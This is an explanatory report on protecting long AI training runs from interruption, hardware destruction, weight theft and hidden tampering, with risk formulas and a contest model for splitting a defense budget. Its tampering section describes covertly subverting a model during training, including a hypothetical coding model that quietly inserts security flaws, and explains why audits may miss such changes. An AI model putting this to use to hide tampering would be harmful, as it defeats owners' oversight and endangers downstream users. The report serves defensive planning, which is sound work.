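# Protection, redundancy and fast recovery as defenses for long AI training runs

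## What is being defended and what each kind of spending buys

A training run is the long computation that turns a large set of random numbers, the model's weights, into a working AI model by repeatedly adjusting them using text and other data. Training a frontier model, one near the limit of current ability, usually takes more than 10,000 chips running continuously for weeks or months, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the networks that join AI chips. Meta's Llama 3, now an old model, took 16,384 chips and 54 days. Newer clusters hold 100,000 chips or more.

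Chip failures and software hangs can interrupt a long training run, and a rival, a hostile state or an insider may want it to fail. Since the 2026 strikes on data centers, owners of large clusters also have to consider physical attack. A limited defense budget can go toward making attacks fail or toward reducing the losses when one succeeds. How to divide it depends first on what could be lost.

### State and capacity

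A run in progress consists of two assets that behave very differently under attack.

One thing to defend is the run's state, meaning everything needed to continue the computation from where it is. State includes the weights, the position in the training data, some settings and random seeds, and the optimizer state, which is a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for every weight and uses to set how far to move it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state from which the run can restart. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) measured a checkpoint for a model with 13 billion weights and found 25 gigabytes of weights, 148 gigabytes of optimizer state and about 80 megabytes of everything else. Most of the checkpoint is therefore optimizer state, which a proper restart needs.

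At the same ratio, a model with 400 billion weights would have a checkpoint of a little over 5 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Keeping a second copy in another city costs almost nothing compared with the cluster.

The other asset is capacity, meaning the chips and the power, cooling and network that let them work together. Capacity can't be copied onto a disk, so duplicating a 100,000-chip cluster takes another 100,000 chips, with the buildings and electricity supply to match. Even partial duplicates are scarce. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the systems that keep training going at the Chinese company behind TikTok. It notes that with tens of thousands of chips in use, there are not enough spare machines to replace the whole set.

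Suppose an attack on day 60 of a training run wipes out the state but leaves the hardware alone. If there is a good copy elsewhere, the run resumes from it and repeats a little work. Without one, sixty days of work are lost. If the attack instead disables the hardware and the checkpoint survives, the run loses only the work done since the last save, but it can't resume until somebody repairs, builds or borrows enough chips to load the checkpoint.

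### Protection, redundancy and recovery

Protection is spending that lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. A guarded perimeter around a data center is the plain example.

Redundancy is capacity, or copies, beyond what the job needs, so that losing some does not stop it. ByteDance keeps "warm standby" machines, already started and already through their self-checks, which can step in for broken ones. Standbys save time because finding a replacement is slow: at Meta, handing the whole job back to the company's cloud and asking for a fresh allocation could take up to five minutes, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic.)

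Recovery means restoring the run after a successful attack, and it is measured in time. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance restarts a run by scheduling new machines, rebuilding the software environment on them, loading the latest checkpoint and recomputing the work done since that checkpoint. This repeated work is the rollback loss. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) traced 23 runs that ended abnormally on a cluster of 504 chips and found an average rollback loss of 0.98 hours. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the loss but takes up more time, and engineers have a standard rule for balancing the two.

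Redundancy and recovery overlap in practice. A standby machine is redundant hardware, and what its owner gets from it is a faster restart.

### Why one failure stops the whole run

Most large runs are synchronous: every chip has to finish the current step before any chip can begin the next. *SPARe* (2026) gives a compact account of why. The cluster divides into N groups, and each group holds a full copy of the model, in pieces, across many chips. At every step group i works through its own share of the data and computes a gradient g_i, a list of corrections with one entry per weight. The groups then pool their results:

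g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

Every group applies the same averaged correction, which keeps all the copies of the model identical, but the average needs all N terms. When one machine fails, its whole group usually stops, because the other machines in the group lack its piece of the model. A single failed chip therefore leaves the sum one term short, and the rest of the cluster waits for the missing term. Usually, every chip then goes back to the last checkpoint and reconnects to the others.

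Someone first has to find the fault, which is hard because a local fault in a synchronous run produces the same symptom everywhere. *SCOUT* (2026) points out that the first machine to report trouble may be affected by a fault elsewhere, and that after a wrong diagnosis the job can restart on the same broken part or load a corrupted state.

Size makes all this worse. The standard measure is the mean time between failures, the average running time between interruptions of the whole system. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, gives the simple relation:

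mean time between failures of the cluster = mean time between interruptions per chip / number of chips

Llama 3's training run had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours across 16,384 chips, or roughly one per chip every five years. At that rate, a synchronous run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 27 minutes. Meta had one every 18 minutes at that scale. Since a restart took up to 10 minutes, only 8 minutes in every 18 went to training, or 44%.

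The 44% is close to goodput, the share of allocated computing time spent on useful training steps. The two measures differ when a run continues on part of its hardware, because the run is still training but its goodput has dropped. Smaller clusters lose little time. Salpekar and colleagues put effective training time at 95–97% for a job on about 32,000 chips, and ByteDance reached 97% over a three-month job on 9,600 chips, losing just under three days in ninety.

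This record is somewhat encouraging for someone planning against attack. Ordinary breakdowns have already forced every large developer to build checkpoints, standbys and automatic restarts, so the owner would have to spend part of the recovery budget anyway. But the reassuring numbers do not apply to the loss of a site, because dividing by the number of chips assumes that they fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons. An attack is a common cause of failure that disables thousands of parts at once, and a handful of standbys cannot replace them. Meta's ten-minute restart took place with nearly all the hardware still working.

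### Expected delay

To compare a guard with a spare machine, both have to be in the same unit. Here the unit is days of delay. The accounting comes from *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), a monograph by RAND, an American policy research institute, which defined risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. For a training run it becomes:

expected delay = chance of an attack × chance that the attack succeeds × delay that a successful attack causes

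Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of being attacked, an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would delay the run by 40 days. The expected delay is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 days. Protection lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while redundancy and recovery shorten the delay if it does. Halving either that chance or the 40-day delay would cut the expected delay to one day, so by this measure it is better to buy whichever reduction costs less.

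The delay consists of the rollback loss and the outage, which is the time the run is stopped or slowed for lack of hardware. If the 40 days are one day of repeated work and 39 days of waiting for chips, perfect checkpointing would save only one day. Backups address the part of the delay that is cheaper to fix, but an owner without access to other hardware would still wait the other 39 days.

RAND judged the chance of attack to be probably the most uncertain of these quantities, because it depends on the goals and abilities of people who hide them. The chance of success and the size of the damage are closer to engineering questions. An owner who does not know whether the chance of attack is 2% or 20% can still work out whether protection or recovery buys more, because that chance multiplies the benefit of both equally. But the total amount worth spending does depend on it.

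That convenience depends on the chance of attack staying the same when the defenses change, and it may not. Louis Anthony Cox raised this objection to product formulas in general in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). He argued that intelligent attackers adapt to what the defender does, and recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response before choosing. Cox also objected that the factors can be correlated. For example, half of all attacks might be weak, with a 10% chance of success and two days of damage, and half strong, with a 90% chance and 40 days. Multiplying the average chance by the average damage gives 0.5 × 21 = 10.5 days per attack, but the true figure is 18.1 because the attacks that get through are mostly the strong ones. Estimating the delay from successful attacks only, which is how the formula defines it,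 corrects the error, though an analyst can easily forget to do this.

An average also doesn't show how much the delay could vary. An expected delay of two days may mean a 5% chance of losing 40 days, and a developer in a close race could care far more about the possible 40-day loss than about the two-day average. The formula can still rank the options, but the owner should look at the bad case separately.

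### The chance that an attack succeeds

How much does protection lower the chance of success? It depends on how hard the other side tries, and the usual way to write that down is a contest success function, a formula giving the chance that an attack succeeds from the resources each side commits. The common version goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it for competitions over political favors. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, treated it as a general model of conflict, war included. With T for attack effort and t for protection, the chance p that the attack succeeds is:

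p = T^m / (T^m + t^m)

The exponent m, called the contest intensity, sets how strongly an advantage in resources affects the outcome. If the two efforts are equal, p is one half for any m. If the attacker commits twice as much as the defender (T = 2, t = 1), then p = 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 when m is 1, and p = 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5 when m is 2.

| Attack effort relative to protection | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
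|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| Four times | 67% | 80% | 94% |

At m = 0, effort makes no difference and each side has an even chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the side with slightly more resources always wins. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes a contest with a low exponent as noisy, meaning that luck counts for a lot. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) associates a low exponent with dispersed targets that are easy to defend, such as First World War trenches with machine guns, and a high exponent with concentrated targets that are easier to attack. A data center campus concentrates enormous value in a small area, which by analogy suggests an exponent above 1, but nobody has measured it.

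The exponent m strongly affects how much effort the defender needs. To reduce an attacker's chance of success to one in ten, the defender needs nine times the attacker's effort when m is 1, but only three times when m is 2. A higher m helps whichever side spends more.

Equal spending does not always buy equal effort. If one unit of protection costs three times as much as one unit of attack, a defender who matches the attacker's spending has a third of the attacker's effort. The attack then succeeds with probability 3/4 at m = 1 and 9/10 at m = 2.

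Under this formula, any attack on an unprotected target is certain to succeed, however weak it is. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, which gives an undefended side some chance. Hausken thinks this is more realistic when the target is sturdy by construction or the attacker is distracted, and a solid building with no guards might well be such a case. In either version, p can be read as the chance of losing the whole target or as the fraction of it that is certain to be lost. The accounting here uses the chance. The difference matters for a synchronous run, because the certain loss of a third of the chips still halts the rest until the job can restart on them.

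Levitin and Hausken (2008), in *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, apply a contest success function to almost the same budget problem, with a defender who splits resources between adding spare elements and protecting them. All such models are short of data. Jia and colleagues found few studies that test contest functions against real outcomes, partly because outsiders can rarely observe effort. Hwang (2009), in *Contest Success Functions*, estimated them from seventeenth-century European battles and from the Second World War, settings very different from a server hall. An owner using the formula would do well to run it at both m = 1 and m = 2, and to distrust any budget split that looks sensible at only one of them.

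## Which losses recovery can undo and which only protection prevents

The expected-delay formula measures harm in days, so it suits only threats whose harm ends once the run is back where it was. An owner dividing a budget therefore starts by asking what harm each threat would leave even after the run is restored.

Security engineers distinguish between availability (the system works when its owner needs it), confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and integrity (nobody has altered anything without permission). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, applies the same distinction to AI. Recovery can restore availability but not confidentiality, and it restores integrity only if someone notices the change and still has a clean copy.

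### Interrupted runs and destroyed hardware

When an attack stops a run but leaves the chips and the checkpoint intact, developers can restart the run from the checkpoint, as they do after ordinary breakdowns. The owner loses the work done since that checkpoint and the time the run is down. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists attacks on power and cooling among the ways to deny an owner the use of a data center.

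Destroyed hardware causes the same two losses, with a far longer outage. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed over 100 specialists and, in November 2024, visited a large data center with former special forces operators. One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When they asked the data center's head of security how long repairs would take, the answer was, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of use for more than six months.

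Comparing the $30,000 attack with the $2 billion facility overstates the damage, because most of the facility would survive. If its owner writes off the $2 billion evenly over five years, six idle months cost $200 million, plus whatever the delay itself costs. That is still several thousand times the cost of the attack. But the attack cost and the repair time are both off-the-cuff estimates from people with relevant experience.

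Waiting for parts would probably take up much of the outage, because Harris and Harris report that many critical components are on back-order for years. A spare component in a warehouse might shorten the outage more than any amount of checkpointing. Protection may also be cheap, since one operator said that simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

Even a complete repair may come too late. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, a developer sabotaged at the wrong moment may never catch up. Thiergart added that nobody knows whether the developer would have days, weeks or months to recover. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to treat one six-month outage as worse than six one-month outages.

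### Theft

After a theft the owner still has the weights, and so does somebody else. There is nothing to restore.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a thief skips the expensive part of AI development. Training takes research, data and huge amounts of computing, while using stolen weights takes only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly two, that had already leaked permanently. Thiergart adds that anyone with the weights can remove the safety training.

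Protecting against theft also conflicts with redundancy, because each extra copy can be stolen. According to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Its optimizer state, which lets the owner resume training, would also let a thief with enough chips continue the run. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among 38 ways weights can be stolen, and from its second security level upward it recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems.

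Suppose that over the course of a run each copy has a 5% chance of destruction and a separate 5% chance of theft, independent of the other copies:

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

A third copy mostly adds risk of theft, because the second already removes nearly all the risk of losing the state. Encryption helps, because a stolen copy is useless without its key. But the owner then has to keep the key safe too. At its highest security level, RAND rules out any means of retrieving a lost key, so an owner who follows that rule and loses the key also loses the checkpoint.

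The size of a model's weights helps protect them from theft. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, notes that weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them and moving them out unseen is difficult. An owner can make it harder by capping the rate at which data leaves the building. At ten megabits per second, the weights of a 400-billion-weight model would take about a week to get out. The cap also slows off-site backups, and the full checkpoint, about seven times larger, would take seven weeks. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such caps extremely useful and nearly harmless to normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

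Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) settle the conflict in favor of secrecy in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting the most capable states. They require each group of machines with direct access to the weights to stay within a single facility, cap the data it can send out, and require encrypted physical media for anything larger. An off-site checkpoint would then have to travel by courier. With one trip a day, the destruction of the site would erase up to a day of work, which most owners could accept. The rule creates a much bigger problem for training spread over several sites. They concede that such training may prove infeasible, and they leave open whether long-distance links can ever be safe enough.

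Algorithms, the methods and know-how behind a model, are harder to protect than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up to the work on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that this knowledge is held in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The experts they consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A theft could erase an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build. Backups cannot restore that advantage, and a second site with its own research staff increases the number of people who know the secrets.

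The harm from a theft shrinks with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a rival who kept up with the field could match a stolen model after sixteen months with a quarter of the original computing. But sixteen months is a long lead to give away, and the owner can't shorten it by spending more on recovery.

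An attacker may also combine theft with sabotage. National security professionals described to Harris and Harris a sequence in which China copies an American developer's most advanced work and then covertly disrupts what the developer does next. Fast recovery would limit the disruption, but China would still have the copy.

### Tampering that nobody notices at first

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker while appearing normal. In both cases the run may carry on, and the owner goes on saving checkpoints that contain the damage. The loss is then:

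work lost = (day of discovery − day of tampering) + time back to the last clean checkpoint

Suppose someone alters a run on day 20 and its owner finds out on day 60. Every checkpoint since day 20 is suspect, so the owner has to go back to an earlier one and repeat 40 days of work. Hourly checkpoints add less than an hour to that and weekly ones add up to a week, but only earlier detection can bring the loss below 40 days.

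The example assumes that a checkpoint from before day 20 still exists. An owner who keeps only the ten most recent checkpoints has lost all 60 days. Keeping one a day for a hundred days would take about 530 terabytes for a 400-billion-weight model, which costs little compared with the cluster. The example also assumes that the owner can date the tampering. If the owner can only narrow it to between day 10 and day 20, the safe restart point is day 10 and the loss grows to 50 days.

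Restoring an earlier state of the run may not be enough, either. If the tampering was in the training data, the restored run will train on the same bad data again unless someone finds and removes it. If it was in the software, the owner has to rebuild the software before restarting.

Discovering a problem after release is even worse. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding model, set in 2028, that quietly inserts security flaws into the software it writes. Its developer finds out nine months after release, when banks, defense contractors and government agencies have already built on the code. They have to rewrite it because they can't tell which parts are safe. The developer could retrain the model in a few months, but that would not repair anyone else's systems.

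RAND states that most advanced intruders, typically state-backed groups, remain in a network undetected for years, and IAPS reports that Chinese state hackers have stayed hidden in critical American networks for months or years. If tampering with a training run took as long to detect, most runs would end before anyone found it. However, these figures come from ordinary networks and may not apply to training runs, which produce signals that office networks don't.

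One such signal is the loss, a running measure of the model's prediction errors. Developers routinely record it with each checkpoint, and Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude damage to the weights would immediately show up as a jump in the loss. Thiergart is more worried about sabotage with a gradual effect, which could waste a developer's resources for a long time without being noticed. They can both be right, because a run that learns 3% more slowly than it should is harder to spot than a sudden jump.

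A digital signature on each checkpoint shows whether the file has been replaced or altered since it was signed. It can't show that the training before that point was free of tampering, because the weights change at every step and there is no correct version to compare them with.

Provenance logs address this by recording how each state came from the one before: the data used, the random seeds, the gradients and the weights before and after. Banerjee and Aarne expect a complete log to create major storage bottlenecks, and a simple calculation supports this. If a step takes ten seconds and the full state is 5.3 terabytes, saving it at every step would take about 46,000 terabytes a day. A lighter log would keep the seeds, the list of data and a short digital fingerprint of the state at each step, and the full state only at checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson also want chain-of-custody records that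 follow data from its arrival to its influence on the weights, but they admit that producing these records without slowing the computation is a serious engineering problem.

With such a log, an auditor can re-run part of the training and compare the results. Suppose the owner saves a checkpoint every hour and the auditor re-runs a random 1% of the hourly segments. If tampering affects every segment, the auditor would catch it after about 100 hours on average, or roughly four days, with a 9% chance of missing it for ten days. In the example above, the owner would repeat about four days of work instead of 40, and the re-runs would add 1% to the computing.

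That calculation is optimistic. Large training runs don't repeat exactly, even without interference, so the auditor has to tell tampering from ordinary variation. Banerjee and Aarne consider repeatable runs promising but in need of more research. A change confined to a single hour would also have a 99% chance of escaping a 1% audit. Re-running a segment on poisoned data reproduces the poisoned result, so the owner still has to check the data and test the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing the model at every checkpoint and examining its internal workings as part of those tests, because testers who look only at the model's answers can miss a dormant behavior.

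Redundancy helps more against tampering than against theft. Owners who keep copies of the training data in several places and compare them regularly can detect a change to any one copy. Write-once storage, which doesn't allow changes to saved files, prevents an intruder from altering old checkpoints and logs. FAI advises owners to plan for intruders who go unnoticed for a long time and for long recoveries, and it notes that the cost of idle chips makes it harder to decide whether to stop and investigate.

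### Common causes

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original. If two sites each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 1%. A 3% chance of an event that disables both at once raises that to about 4%. Adding a third site with the same weakness lowers the chance of losing them all only to 3.1%, so once there are two sites, it is far better to remove the shared weakness than to add another copy.

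The simplest case is shared credentials. If one administrator account can write to both the main storage and the backup, whoever steals that account can erase both. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve critical operations on protected models. If the same rule applied to deleting checkpoints, and each person had separate credentials, it would prevent someone with a single stolen account from erasing both copies.

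Software can also be a common cause of loss. Operators control a cluster through a management network that can start, stop and update every machine, and FAI warns that a compromise there can spread across the whole cluster. Two sites that share a management system therefore don't provide redundancy against such a compromise.

Suppliers are harder to separate. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that supervise a server even when its main processor is off. A flaw in those chips could affect an owner's main cluster, its spare cluster and its backup cloud provider. Thiergart and colleagues address the problem for links between facilities by requiring two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. Doing the same for every component would be slow and expensive, and sometimes there is no second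 supplier.

Dependence on a supplier can also lengthen the repair. IAPS notes that American data centers rely on Chinese components. Harris and Harris note this too, and expect deliveries to slow as China gives priority to its own projects. If China were also the attacker, it would have some control over how long the outage lasted.

### What protection consists of and what it costs

RAND's five security levels are the usual standard for protection. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system should withstand, and it builds on the measures of the level below.

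| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centers, few and monitored copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat program, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
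| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

If each of eight independent layers stops half of all attempts, one attempt in 256 gets through. If a single account opens all eight, the layers are not independent and amount to one.

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and on published evidence. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels also cover only theft. Harris and Harris object that they leave out attacks meant to disable or destroy a data center, so a high level is no evidence that a site would survive one. Guards and access controls work against both theft and sabotage, but shielding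 against eavesdropping doesn't protect a site from a strike.

At the top level, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a network with no outside connection, shielded rooms without windows, and at least two people with the highest clearance present at all times. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They aim to make this protection possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could then put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

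Developers started far below that. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. An expert whom Harris and Harris interviewed that year estimated that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. IAPS agrees that designing security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. It also expects private firms to spend too little, because they don't bear all the harm a breach would do to national security.

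RAND judged SL5, the top security level, impossible in 2024. In August 2026, its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could already build SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technology, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access. That conclusion doesn't extend to training, because researchers change the software and move large amounts of data throughout a run. Standards are developing slowly. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for data center security. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, published the same month, covers the computing environment and leaves the site, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to separate work.

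Few of these figures are measurements. The eight-month halving comes from evaluations of real models, and ASPEED's 70% is a market share. The cost of disabling a data center, the six months to repair it, the timetables for SL4 and SL5, and the security levels developers have reached are expert judgments, some from one person. An owner should therefore test a budget against outages of both two and twelve months.

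Protection also slows people down throughout a run. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming on machines with direct access to the weights, and require all code to be tested and signed before it runs there. If such rules lengthened a hundred-day run by 3%, the owner would lose three days for certain. That is more than the two days of expected delay in the earlier example, so the risk of interruption alone would not justify the rules. The added risk of theft or hidden tampering might justify them, so an owner considering strict protection has to put some value on those losses, even though they are hard to express in days.

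| Threat | What protection does | What redundancy does | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption, hardware intact | Lowers the chance | Standby machines shorten the outage | Restores the run, at the price of the rollback loss |
| Destroyed hardware | Lowers the chance, sometimes cheaply | Spare parts and spare compute shorten the outage | Restores the run once hardware is available |
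| Destroyed checkpoints | Lowers the chance | A separate copy saves the work | Works only if a copy survives |
| Theft of weights | Lowers the chance; the only defense | Gives a thief more places to try | Nothing |
| Theft of algorithms | Lowers the chance; the only defense | Extra research sites add people who know the secrets | Nothing |
| Tampering found during the run | Lowers the chance; logs and audits speed up detection | Old checkpoints give a clean restart point; separate copies reveal changes | Restores the run, but all work since the tampering is lost |
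| Tampering found after release | Lowers the chance | Old checkpoints make retraining cheaper | Repairs the model but not the harm to its users |
| Common cause | Lowers the chance of the shared failure | Little, unless the copies differ in credentials, software and suppliers | Works only from copies that the shared failure missed |

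## Dividing a budget between preventing attacks and recovering from them

Only protection works against theft, but the owner can choose how to divide the budget between prevention and recovery when defending against interruptions and destroyed hardware. Economists worked out the basic tradeoff long before anyone trained a large model.

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025) still use these definitions in *Prevention and Precaution*, a survey for an insurance handbook. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, applies them to computer systems, classing firewalls and access controls as self-protection and backups and disaster recovery as self-insurance. Standby machines would also be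 self-insurance, so models with only two kinds of spending combine redundancy and recovery into one item, usually called recovery.

### How the two kinds of spending interact

The expected delay from an attack is the chance that it succeeds times the delay it then causes, so spending on prevention makes spending on recovery less valuable, and vice versa. If a successful attack delays the run by 40 days, guards who cut its chance of success from 50% to 25% save 10 days per attempt on average. Once faster recovery has reduced the delay to 8 days, the same guards save only 2.

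Ehrlich and Becker also argued, in a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, that insurance usually discourages self-protection if the insurer can't observe it, because the main effect of a policy is to "narrow the differences between incomes in different states". In the model of corporate security in *Building cybersecurity resilience* (Dong, Zhen and colleagues, 2024), buying insurance likewise lowers spending on defense. Insurance may have the opposite effect if the insurer can see the guards and charges less for a guarded site.

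Dividing the budget between prevention and recovery is best when both have diminishing returns, so that the first few guards and the first few spare machines reduce the expected delay more than later ones. The expected delay is the chance of an attack multiplied by the delay it would cause, but this alone doesn't favor a mixture. If every $10 million halved either the chance or the delay, spending $30 million would leave an eighth of the original expected delay, however the owner divided the three payments.

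Cautious owners should lean toward recovery. If a run has a 5% chance of losing 40 days, halving either the chance or the delay cuts the expected loss to one day. But halving the chance leaves a 2.5% risk of losing the full 40 days, while halving the delay limits the loss to 20. Chong credits Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1985) with showing that greater risk aversion has a more dependable effect on self-insurance (reducing the size of a loss) than on self-protection (reducing its probability). *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* adds that, when people can also save, the more risk-averse always buy more self-insurance, but buy more self-protection only if the loss is unlikely enough. If protection fails, an owner who paid for it is slightly worse off than one who didn't.

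The way a company measures risk can also determine the split. Chong compares two common measures. Value-at-Risk at the 95% level is the smallest figure that the loss exceeds no more than 5% of the time. For a run with a 5% chance of a 40-day delay, it is zero. Chong proves that an owner who minimizes this measure plus the cost of the defenses never needs to buy both protection and recovery. The best plan is to buy nothing, just enough protection to bring the chance of a delay down to 5%, or only recovery. Tail Value-at-Risk is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. It is 40 days for the same run and falls to 20 if the owner halves either the chance or the length of the delay, so minimizing it can justify buying both defenses. A board that asks only for the chance of serious interruption to be no more than 5% therefore gives its staff no reason to prepare for the interruptions that still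 happen.

### A contest with a recovery phase

The analysis so far does not include an opponent. In *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, Paarporn and Xu (2024) model a defender with budget X and an attacker with budget Y, in the same units, who compete over n nodes. The nodes represent computers on a network, but they could equally be storage systems or sites. The number of nodes is fixed, whereas other models let the defender build more.

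The defender divides a budget of at most X between protecting each node i (x_i) and recovering it (r_i). The attacker divides a budget Y into attacks y_i. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

In the first phase, node i falls with probability y_i / (y_i + x_i), which is the contest success function with an intensity of 1. In the second phase, a fallen node returns to service after a random time. The recovery rate is:

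rate = (d_i + r_i) / (d_i + r_i + e_i)

and the average recovery time is one divided by that rate:

average time = 1 + e_i / (d_i + r_i)

Here d_i is the node's existing recovery capacity, and e_i is the difficulty of recovery. The recovery rate never exceeds 1, so one unit of time is the average recovery time with unlimited spending. A node whose total recovery capacity equals e_i takes twice as long on average. Recovery time starts when the node falls, so it includes the time to notice the attack, and money for faster detection counts as recovery spending.

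Each node also has an importance v_i, the cost of having it down for one unit of time. The expected cost adds up over the nodes:

expected cost = Σ [y_i / (y_i + x_i)] × v_i × [1 + e_i / (d_i + r_i)]

Each node's expected delay is the chance that an attack succeeds times the delay it causes, as in the expected-delay formula, but here both depend on how much the attacker and defender spend. In the model, an attack is certain to happen, but a lower chance of attack would not change the best way to split the budget.

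The defender tries to minimize the cost that the attacker tries to maximize. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each side, where neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. Paarporn and Xu reduce finding an equilibrium to choosing a single number, even when there are many nodes.

The first step is to hold the recovery plan fixed, which also fixes the defender's loss if node i falls, w_i = v_i × [1 + e_i / (d_i + r_i)]. This leaves an ordinary contest over n prizes, and in its known solution both sides divide their resources in proportion to these losses. The ratio of attack to protection is therefore the same at every node, and if R is the total spent on recovery, each node falls with probability Y / (Y + X − R).

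Next they find the cheapest way to divide R among the nodes. The best plan makes d_i + r_i proportional to the square root of e_i × v_i, and nodes that already have more than their share get nothing. That leaves only R to choose:

minimize over R: [Y / (Y + X − R)] × (lowest total of the prices w_i that R can buy)

This expression is convex (bowl-shaped) in R, so it has one lowest point and the game has one equilibrium. Its value at that point is the same whichever side has to commit first, so the defender loses nothing if the attacker learns the plan, and an owner who trusted this model could publish the budget.

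### How the attacker's strength changes the split

With a single node, the minimum has a short formula:

R = √(e² + e(d + X + Y)) − (e + d)

If the result is negative, recovery gets nothing, and if it exceeds X, recovery gets the whole budget.

Suppose X = 1, e = 0.5 and d = 0, so the defender has no recovery capacity yet. Against an attacker with negligible resources, recovery should get 37% of the budget. That share rises to 50% at Y = 0.5, 82% at Y = 2, and 100% from Y = 3 onward.

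The best split puts less into protection as the attacker's strength, Y, increases. One more unit of protection lowers the chance that an attack succeeds by a fraction of about 1 / (Y + x), where x is the protection already in place, so it helps less when Y is large. One more unit of recovery shortens the outage by a fraction e / [(d + r)(d + r + e)], which doesn't depend on Y. The best split makes the two fractions equal. At Y = 0.5 with the budget divided evenly, both equal 1. If the fastest possible recovery took 10 days, that split would mean a 50% chance of a 20-day outage.

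The 37% against a weak attacker has a different explanation. When Y is tiny, the expected cost of any plan is nearly proportional to Y, so a weaker attacker lowers the expected cost of every plan by about the same factor and doesn't change which plan is best. And with d = 0, a defender who spends nothing on recovery never recovers.

Small errors in the split raise the expected cost only slightly. At Y = 2, the expected cost is 1.48 with the best split, 1.50 with the whole budget in recovery, and 1.60 with an even split. Giving recovery only 20% of the budget is much worse, with an expected cost of 2.50.

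Y measures effort, so the attacker's dollars count for more where attack is cheaper than protection. For an amateur with $30,000 facing a $50 million security program, Y is close to zero, and most of the defender's money should go to protection. The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion. Against a defender with $100 million, Y would be 10, and the attack would succeed 91% of the time even if the defender spent everything on protection. In this model, such a defender should stop trying to keep the attacker out. But the model counts only downtime, and the same guards and access controls also prevent theft, which recovery can't undo. The formula therefore applies only to the money left after the owner has paid for protection against theft.

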